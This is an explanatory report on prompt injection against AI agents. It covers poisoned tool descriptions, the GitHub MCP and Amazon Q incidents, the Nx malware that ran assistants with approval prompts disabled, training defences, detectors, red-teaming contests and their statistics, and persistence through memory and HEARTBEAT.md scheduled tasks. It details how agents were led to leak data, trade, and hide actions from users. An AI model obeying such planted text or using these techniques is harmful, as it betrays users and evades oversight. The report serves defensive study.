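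An attacker can poison a tool by planting instructions in its description. For example, the description of a currency converter could explain the tool accurately, then instruct the agent to read a private file and include its contents as an extra argument. The user sees a currency converter and connects it. According to MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, such tools may enter through AI software or a remote tool that the user connects, and may inject instructions or invoke further tools.

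An attacker who writes a tool's description is in a stronger position than one who writes a web page. The model reads the description before the task begins, and the description may affect how the model uses other tools even if it never calls the poisoned one. Since OpenAI places function descriptions in the system message, text planted there may also carry more weight than the same text in a search result. And because the server supplies the list of tools, its owner can change a description after the user has approved the tool. The harm depends on what else the agent can do, so a poisoned currency converter can't steal files if the agent has no way to read them.

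Chu lists a malicious server with instructions hidden in its tool descriptions as one of three "production incidents", but describes what such a server can do rather than a particular theft. The best-known demonstration of a leak through MCP involved a legitimate server. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server and posted a public bug report containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to deal with the reports, it followed those instructions and leaked private information, including salary details, as the BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue* recounts. No real data leaked, because this was a test environment.

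The attacker in that demonstration needed only the ability to file a public report, the same route as in the Sentry case. Nobody had tampered with the server or its tool descriptions. The report led to a leak because the agent's GitHub token covered the user's private projects as well as the public one. The attacker couldn't open the private projects but could use the report to instruct an agent that could, which is a modern form of Hardy's confused deputy. The server therefore had no faulty line of code to patch, and Invariant's remedy was to limit the agent's access, for example to one project per session.

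The connected service may also be another agent. Unit 42, a security research group, linked a financial assistant to a malicious research agent, according to NetworkTigers. The user had asked only for research, but the research agent slipped instructions into the exchange, and the assistant bought 10 shares. An assistant that could read market data but not trade could have received the same messages without buying anything.

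### The software itself

An attacker can also change the programs around the model. This usually requires a break-in, but it lets the attacker choose exactly what the model receives and when.

In July 2025, someone outside Amazon added code to the source files of the company's Q extension, which adds an AI assistant to a popular code editor. Amazon shipped the code to users in an ordinary release. The code instructed the assistant to wipe users' files and delete their cloud resources. In its security bulletin, Amazon said the attacker had used an access token with overly broad permissions in its build system. The company also said that a syntax error kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything. Amazon revoked the credentials, removed the code and released a new version.

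The victims would have done nothing except let their editor update. The instruction relied on the assistant's ability to run commands and use any cloud credentials on the developer's machine. It came with the vendor's product, so even a user who distrusted every web page and email would have had no reason to distrust it. Apart from luck, the defence that mattered was control over who could change Amazon's source files.

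Attackers can sometimes get their instructions into an AI system without breaking into anything. Models tend to invent plausible names for software packages that don't exist, and NetworkTigers describes research in which investigators registered such names in advance and put their own content there. Agents looked for the packages, found the investigators' versions and ran the code in them.

A month after the Amazon incident, attackers compromised Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects, and used it to give instructions to unaltered AI assistants on victims' machines. They stole the token that Nx's maintainers used to publish releases and put malicious versions on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Installing one of these versions started a script that collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for command-line AI assistants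 from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the assistant with approval prompts disabled and gave it written instructions to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. The script then uploaded what it had gathered to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The registry removed the malicious versions within hours, but victims still had to replace every leaked credential.

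In most of the earlier cases, a stranger's text arrives as data, and the attack works if the model acts on it as though it came from someone entitled to give instructions. The Amazon and Nx attacks did not rely on that mistake. The code in Amazon's extension was written to give the assistant its instruction as a direct request. The Nx malware was already running under the victim's account, so it could start the assistant as the victim would and submit its request as user input. Even a model that perfectly separated user requests from document contents would have attributed the malware's request to the user, because it had no evidence that a script had written it.

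Training a model to resist planted text therefore would not help here, but training it to refuse harmful requests could, since a model may decline to search for passwords no matter who asks. The approval prompts could also have helped, which is presumably why the malware turned them off.

Hardy's confused deputy doesn't fit this case well either. The customer in Hardy's example couldn't write to the billing file and needed the compiler to do it, whereas the Nx malware could already read the victim's files. The assistant made the malware's search more flexible, because the attackers could describe the kind of file they wanted in ordinary language and let the assistant work out where such files might be on each machine.

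A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, falls between these cases. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by Manifold Security in which another browser extension forged a mouse click to start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks. Claude could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack exploited the assistant's ordinary code, which never checked whether the click came from the user, and the model received a task that Anthropic had written. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, and as critical when the user has set Claude to act without asking.

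The table compares the main cases. For most victims, the fatal step was a normal part of their work.

| Route and case | What the attacker must control | What the victim does | Permission abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content read during a task: Manus | An email to the victim | Connects an inbox to the agent | Running code while handling mail |
| Work data: false Sentry errors | A public key for submitting reports | Asks the agent to fix open errors | Running commands with the developer's rights |
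| Work data through an honest server: GitHub demonstration | A public bug report | Asks the agent to deal with the reports | A token that also covers private projects |
| Material under inspection: Friendly Fire | Files in a third-party library | Asks for a security review | Running commands that no person has approved |
| Poisoned tool description | A tool or server | Connects the tool, perhaps without ever using it | Whatever the agent's other tools can reach |
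| The assistant's own software: Amazon Q | The vendor's source files | Installs an update | Deleting files and cloud resources |
| Other software on the machine: Nx | The right to publish a package | Installs the package | The user's own account, with approval prompts switched off |

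## Why do models follow planted instructions, and how far does training help?

Most of the attacks described so far work because a model acts on text that its user never meant it to obey. This happens because software converts the entire context into one series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the series and repeats until its reply is complete. It generates tool calls the same way. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email are all earlier tokens in the series, and any of them can change the prediction.

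The harness uses special role tokens to mark where each part begins. In training, the model sees many examples in which the right answer obeys text in the system role and treats tool results as information. The markers therefore make obedience more or less likely, but they can't guarantee or prevent it. An operating system, by contrast, checks file permissions before every write and refuses if the permission is missing. No comparable check happens before a model produces its next token.

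A careful harness controls how text becomes tokens, so it can stop outsiders from inserting the genuine markers. It can't stop them from imitating a marker, or anything else the model has learned to trust. An enforced boundary would make such imitations useless, but they have worked in contests to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public contest, lists imitation system instructions among the most common successful techniques, and variants of them worked against every model in the contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest, in which the technique with the highest success rate was planted text written to look like the model's own reasoning.

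Developers can't simply train away a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, because they want the model to follow unfamiliar instructions, sometimes including those in a library's documentation.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, the older attack that gave prompt injection its name. SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a command, which the database runs. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill the placeholder. If the text contains a command, the database searches for a customer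 with that name instead of running it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. These queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that databases already make between commands and stored values. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Detectors, training and labels are attempts to add one. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection.

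David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler by replacing file names with capabilities, but a programmer can't make a model immune to confusion by rearranging its inputs. David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, to limit the damage with ordinary software around the model, and to avoid using a model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

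The argument about guarantees is persuasive, but it can't establish how often attacks work. A model with no enforced boundary might follow half of all planted instructions or one in a million, and the rate can only be found by testing. Even a perfect separator would fail to stop some attacks, such as the false Sentry errors, where the agent would still have had to judge whether the advice in the data was sound.

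### Training a model to discount planted text

Training can make the learned cues stronger. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a widely cited method for this, called the "instruction hierarchy". They ranked the operator's instructions above the user's and the user's above tool results, then generated training examples in which the sources either agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had never seen those that conflicted with them. In the Alice task, the desired response is to send the report to Alice and ignore the line asking for a second copy.

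The model first has to notice that a planted instruction conflicts with what the user wants. It will recognize that copying in another address is a problem only if it understands that the user wanted nobody else to have the report. The conflict is harder to notice when the planted text is written to look like a detail of the task, such as a company rule about who receives quarterly reports.

StruQ (short for "structured queries"), a method from the University of California, Berkeley, has the application supply instructions and data separately. A small program puts each in its own section, using reserved markers, and deletes anything resembling those markers from the data. The researchers then trained models on examples in which the data section contained instructions and the correct answer ignored them. The separation is weaker than in a parameterised query. Ordinary code can keep fake markers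 out of the data, but both sections still enter the model as one sequence, and the model learns to ignore commands in the data section only through training. StruQ also suits fixed software better than agents, because the application has to know beforehand which text the model should never obey.

SecAlign, a successor from Berkeley and Meta, uses preference training. Each input that contains an injected instruction is paired with a desirable answer, which does the user's task, and an undesirable one, which obeys the injection. Training makes the desirable answer more probable relative to the undesirable one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Meta's SecAlign-70B, trained this way, was one of the 13 targets in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. They group it with the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), which attackers generally broke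 more often than Claude or GPT models. The contest didn't include the same model without SecAlign training, so the results can't show how much the method helped.

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the attacks that work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model the company built for this purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models, in simulated scenarios where the attacker controlled part of a file, an email, a web page or a tool's output. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gained nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

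An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, much like those that did best in the public contest. OpenAI reports that their success rates reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but were below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. It also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. These are the company's own measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private for fear of misuse.

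A larger collection of attacks doesn't always make better training material. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities. They ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

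Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen ones where simple attacks already worked, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. They attribute this to the tools rewording a trick once it succeeds, so that the model learns to resist a few techniques in thousands of versions. Both tools check for variety, but the check measures differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

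The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. According to Zorz, standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. That matters because agents trained by other methods can learn to stop work whenever something looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but also lets anyone halt the user's task by sending a suspicious email.

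### Detectors

A detector reads incoming content and tries to flag planted instructions before the agent acts on them. The simplest kind looks for known phrases, such as a demand to ignore previous instructions. David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. More sophisticated detectors are models, which can recognise wording that no list contains. But like the agent, they make predictions from tokens that include the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text intended to influence both the detector's verdict and the agent.

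Even a detector that nobody has manipulated can miss planted text that reads like normal business writing, as the line in the quarterly report does. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past a detector called PromptArmor. The planted text described collecting a company's chat messages and sending them to an outside website as a routine audit step after a new employee joins, and it never told the agent to disregard anything. Many of the defences tested in the paper stopped nearly all attacks that used the classic override phrases but gave limited protection against text presented as part of a normal workflow.

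Defences did worse when the attacker knew which one was in place and could keep revising the text. Those that had done well against fixed attacks now let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of attacks. A defence proposed by He and colleagues runs the agent again with the commands in outside content weakened and checks whether it still makes the same call. It let through 6.6% when the agent used Gemini 2.5. The researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals, so the gap should be treated with some caution, and an attacker who knew this much would be rare. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues also found that attacks adapted to a particular defence could bypass published defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

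False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one of them malicious, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. An operator who finds this intolerable will make the detector less sensitive, and the attacks most like ordinary documents will get through first.

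Detectors still have some value because they stop careless attackers and can alert an operator to attempted attacks. They also make a trained agent harder to attack, since the attacker has to deceive both the detector and the agent. The detector adds less protection if the same wording deceives both, which is likely if their developers trained them on similar examples.

### Why fixed tests go out of date

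Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, in 2024. Its four environments simulate an office workspace, a travel service, the Slack messaging app and a bank. Each test combines a legitimate user task with a planted one. The agent might have to summarise several messages, one of which contains an instruction to send money. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. Papers published in 2026 still use AgentDojo as a common measure, but its standard attacks are public, so anyone can build a defence against them.

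NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated the problem on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The best of the standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's system.

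An average success rate can conceal which attacks are dangerous because it counts harmless and harmful actions alike. CAISI looked separately at five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%. The agent ran a malicious script in a large share of attempts, but the large theft of files succeeded much less often. NIST points out that a rare success at stealing a great deal of data may matter more than frequent success at sending a harmless email.

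### Two public competitions

Competitions keep the attacks current by paying people to invent new ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break a rule, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

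Attacks typed in by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden text, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. One likely reason is that developers had spent years training models to refuse users' harmful requests and much less time on hostile tool results. The two kinds of attack didn't always have the same targets, so the gap may partly reflect that difference. These rates are higher than the roughly 3% of individual attempts that succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million) because a session could contain several attempts.

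The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios. Because each attack had already worked on at least one model, the test measured how well a model withstands a collection of proven attacks, which is roughly what it faces once criminals begin sharing them.

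The later contest, also run by Gray Swan, concentrated on indirect injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it, a requirement that matters outside a laboratory. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and presented the rest as normal. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

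Attackers in the contest could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, but more skilled attackers could exceed them. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of the contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that a low score in a contest can mean people haven't yet found the attacks that work. GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

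Attacks transferred from strong models to weak ones far more easily than the reverse. The 44 attacks selected from those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers used one template to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant model.

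The paper's co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the contest. However, the contest hid the models' names and put them in a different random order for each participant, which makes it hard for anyone to favour a particular company. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened another contest for attacks on agents, with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

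### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but what they disclose varies widely. VentureBeat compared the documents for several models from early 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks arriving through connected services. Google's documents for Gemini 3 contained no injection test. Publishing more also gives critics more to quote. In Anthropic's results for the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat found attack success rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the attack came in.

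The attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July, are among the lowest published for 2026. Anthropic tested the model on a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because Claude models were already close to the best possible score on that one. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 attempts for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes competitors' results from the same tests, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also within 15 attempts. All of these figures come from Anthropic, although outsiders helped design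 the test.

Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). That result is impressive, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 about one time in twenty, and attackers don't choose at random. The protection around the model matters too, since VentureBeat puts the attack success rate for an Opus 4.8 browser agent at about 31% without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

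OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret. The company says that Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are typed into the chat. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the smaller Terra and 2.94% against Luna, also smaller, in an August update to the system card, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks on Sol therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones.

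On Anthropic's benchmark, the same training seems to have achieved very little. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The three versions also rank in the opposite order. Schneier on Security reports 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, whereas Luna did best by a small margin in OpenAI's tests. Neither set of tests was neutral, since a competitor ran one and the model's developer ran the other, but the results could differ without either side being dishonest. OpenAI tested with attacks from its own programme, while the benchmark draws on attacks that people invented in a public contest. A model can become very good at resisting the first kind without improving much against the second, which would fit what happened to the small Qwen model.

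In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing independent safety test results for newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* says the company writes the tests itself and keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did nearly as well as Google's. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also works with the companies it rates, and it developed a separate set of 12 benchmarks with Nvidia.

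An operator can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a model against which attacks succeed 2.3% of the time rather than 94.3%. But no published success rate of zero has held up under a long attack by people free to change their methods.

### How small rates add up

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that an attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 in a row all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

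1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. In general, with a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Sending another email costs almost nothing, and an agent that reads an inbox every day gives the sender a new chance each time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results show that they usually aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for a Gray Swan test at one, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these and three other results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The tests differ in their attacks and scenarios, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

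| Model and source of the figures | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five planted tasks (NIST) | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
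| Claude Opus 5 (TechFeed) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The real figure is lower than the prediction every time. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeating an attack helps only where it has some chance of working. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others. That is 43% overall, compared with the 63% predicted from the average.

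Other effects push the real figure up. A person who watches an attempt fail can change the wording, so the tenth attempt may be better than the first. NIST repeated the same attacks 25 times and relied only on variation in the model's replies, whereas a real attacker would change a text that kept failing. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for most models, but for several the rate jumped when someone apparently found a method that worked widely and others reused it. But defenders can also react. David C points out that attackers usually need to refine their methods, and the failed tool calls they cause along the way may expose them.

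An attacker who will accept any victim doesn't need the outcomes of an attack to be independent. A planted instruction that works 1% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents will succeed about 100 times on average either way. When outcomes are related, though, the successes can cluster. If many of the agents use the same model, the attack may do nothing for months and then, after a small change in wording, work on thousands of them at once.

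### Do more capable models resist better?

There is some sign that, within a family of related models, better models recognise tricks more easily. In the later contest, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Anthropic's tests of the GPT-5.6 models show the same order, but OpenAI's tests show the opposite.

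Across companies, a model's capability is only weakly linked to how hard it is to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but with so few models, a correlation this strong would often arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Similarly, in the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, although it was far larger and better on most tests of ability.

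CAISI, which helped to analyse the later contest, reaches a similar view in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, and adds that its own tests found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than the leading American ones. These differences most plausibly reflect how much effort each developer puts into training its models to resist injection. Newer models have often had more of this training, which can make their resistance look like a result of general ability. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the contest's selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is more capable, but Google may also have trained it harder against injection, and the test can't separate the two effects.

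Letting a model reason longer before acting has had small and inconsistent effects. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found a slight improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini. In the later tests, the selected attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% against the version without it. Most of the models in that contest ran with reasoning off, so its results may not apply to agents that normally run with reasoning on.

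Greater ability can also help the attacker. Manus ran an attacker's disguised code while trying to decode it, and a weaker model might have passed over the text as gibberish. In CAISI's ransom task, the agent had to find the five largest files, email them, delete the originals, remove the sent message and write the demand. An agent that fails halfway through counts as having resisted, even though it accepted the instruction. A more capable agent that also accepted it would be more likely to finish.

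## How does one accepted instruction grow into a larger attack?

An attacker who gets an agent to follow one planted instruction can use that instruction to set up more. The agent might save the attacker's text for later sessions, check a web page for new instructions, or send a copy of the text to someone else's assistant. Brodt and colleagues call text that works this way "promptware", meaning malware that starts with a prompt. They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe ordinary computer intrusions.

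### The seven stages

This table tallies the 36 studies and incidents that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, which date from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Stage | What it means when the attack is text | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text reaches the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | 33 |
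| Reconnaissance | The model searches its own context and tools for things the attacker could use | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions, in stored data or in the agent's memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker can edit | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The text spreads its effects to another agent, program or user | 11 |
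| Actions on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out files | 36 |

Two of these names mean something different here than in ordinary security. Privilege escalation usually means gaining access rights, but in most of these attacks the agent's credentials stay the same and the model becomes more likely to use them as the attacker directs. The attacker gains the use of the user's rights at the first stage, as in Hardy's confused deputy.

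In a promptware attack, reconnaissance comes after the break-in, not before it as it normally does, because text on a public web page may reach an agent whose tools the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker can tell the model to find out what it has access to and choose the next step accordingly. This happened in only one of the 36 cases. Most attackers wrote their text for a particular product and already knew which tools it had.

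Command and control requires an instruction that persists across conversations and an agent that reads from the internet. In a demonstration from October 2024, a web page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. At the start of each new conversation, ChatGPT opened the next numbered page in a public GitHub project and followed the comment there. The attacker could change ChatGPT's orders by editing the GitHub pages, without contacting the victim again. The other example of command and control is a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot. Some attackers instead used the agent to install conventional remote-control software, after which they no longer needed the model.

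Attackers can skip these stages, merge them or carry out several at once. Brodt and colleagues offer the list as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

### How many attacks get beyond the early stages?

The paper gives three different totals for attacks that cross four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in a summary table. The full list of cases also contains 22 such attacks. The 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone, so the introduction probably leaves out seven attacks from 2024. No attack crosses more than five stages.

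Even the count of 22 attacks with at least four stages depends on generous scoring. EchoLeak, which stole data through an image in Copilot's reply, counts as four stages. Its "persistence" was an email sitting in an inbox until Copilot retrieved it. Its "privilege escalation" was Copilot automatically mixing outside email with internal files, which isn't a jailbreak. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence involve this kind of waiting. If waiting in a mailbox or calendar doesn't count as a separate stage, five of the 22 attacks drop to three stages, leaving 17 attacks with at least four.

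The reviewers also scored some of their own work. Nassi, one of the four reviewers, co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the only one with reconnaissance.

The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 0 of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) in the final period. Three cases are too few for a good baseline, and the increase since 2024 is modest for such small samples. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, mostly researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers found interesting to attempt. Changes in the products probably contributed too, because added features such as memory make more kinds of attack possible.

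### Changing what the agent will read tomorrow

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, where it can manage calendars, browse the web and run commands. In February 2026 researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed how a single web page could take lasting control of it. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, describe the attack:

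1. The user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains planted text, part of which imitates the model's own reasoning.
2. The model runs a command that downloads and starts the researchers' script. OpenClaw doesn't ask the user for approval.
3. The script adds instructions to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which lists tasks for the agent to carry out every 30 minutes by default.
4. Every half hour, the model visits the researchers' server, looks for new tasks and does them.
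5. One of those tasks sends the server the keys and tokens for the user's other services, which OpenClaw keeps in an unencrypted file.

By step 2 the researchers could already run any program they liked, so they didn't need the model for the rest. They kept using it to show other weaknesses. A real attacker might also keep using the model, because a few extra lines in a text file may attract less attention than an unfamiliar program.

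The altered file also gives the attacker's text higher priority. OpenClaw copies HEARTBEAT.md and several other files into the system prompt at the start of each session, so text from a stranger's web page ends up in the part of the input that the model has learned to obey above all others. Training a model to respect that priority now helps the attacker. The instructions remain after the conversation is closed, even if the web page is taken down.

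An attacker can poison the agent's memory without a script. OpenClaw keeps its memory of the user in another text file, and a simple planted instruction got the model to edit that file. The model wrote only in capital letters in every session from then on. An attacker could instead save a false email address for Alice, and the agent would send her next report there.

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a demonstration in which planted text led the agent to add a chat channel that the attacker controlled. It also shows how an attacker could change a file of standing context and use scheduled tasks to keep the agent listening for orders. MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw describes a different attack, which starts when the user clicks a link. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation in OpenClaw's configuration and run commands directly on the host machine.

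Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* demonstrates remote control of NanoClaw, another assistant, using scheduled tasks to maintain that control. It describes the attack as very easy, but also notes that NanoClaw didn't specify a model and so defaulted to an old one, probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that scheduled tasks can keep an attack going than that a current model would accept the first instruction. McCauley and colleagues also give no success rate for their demonstration.

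### Waiting for the user to say thank you

An assistant can also read planted text at one point in a conversation and act on it later. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations whose titles contained instructions. In one demonstration, the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and Gemini read out the list. When the user then typed "thank you", Gemini opened the windows in the user's home.

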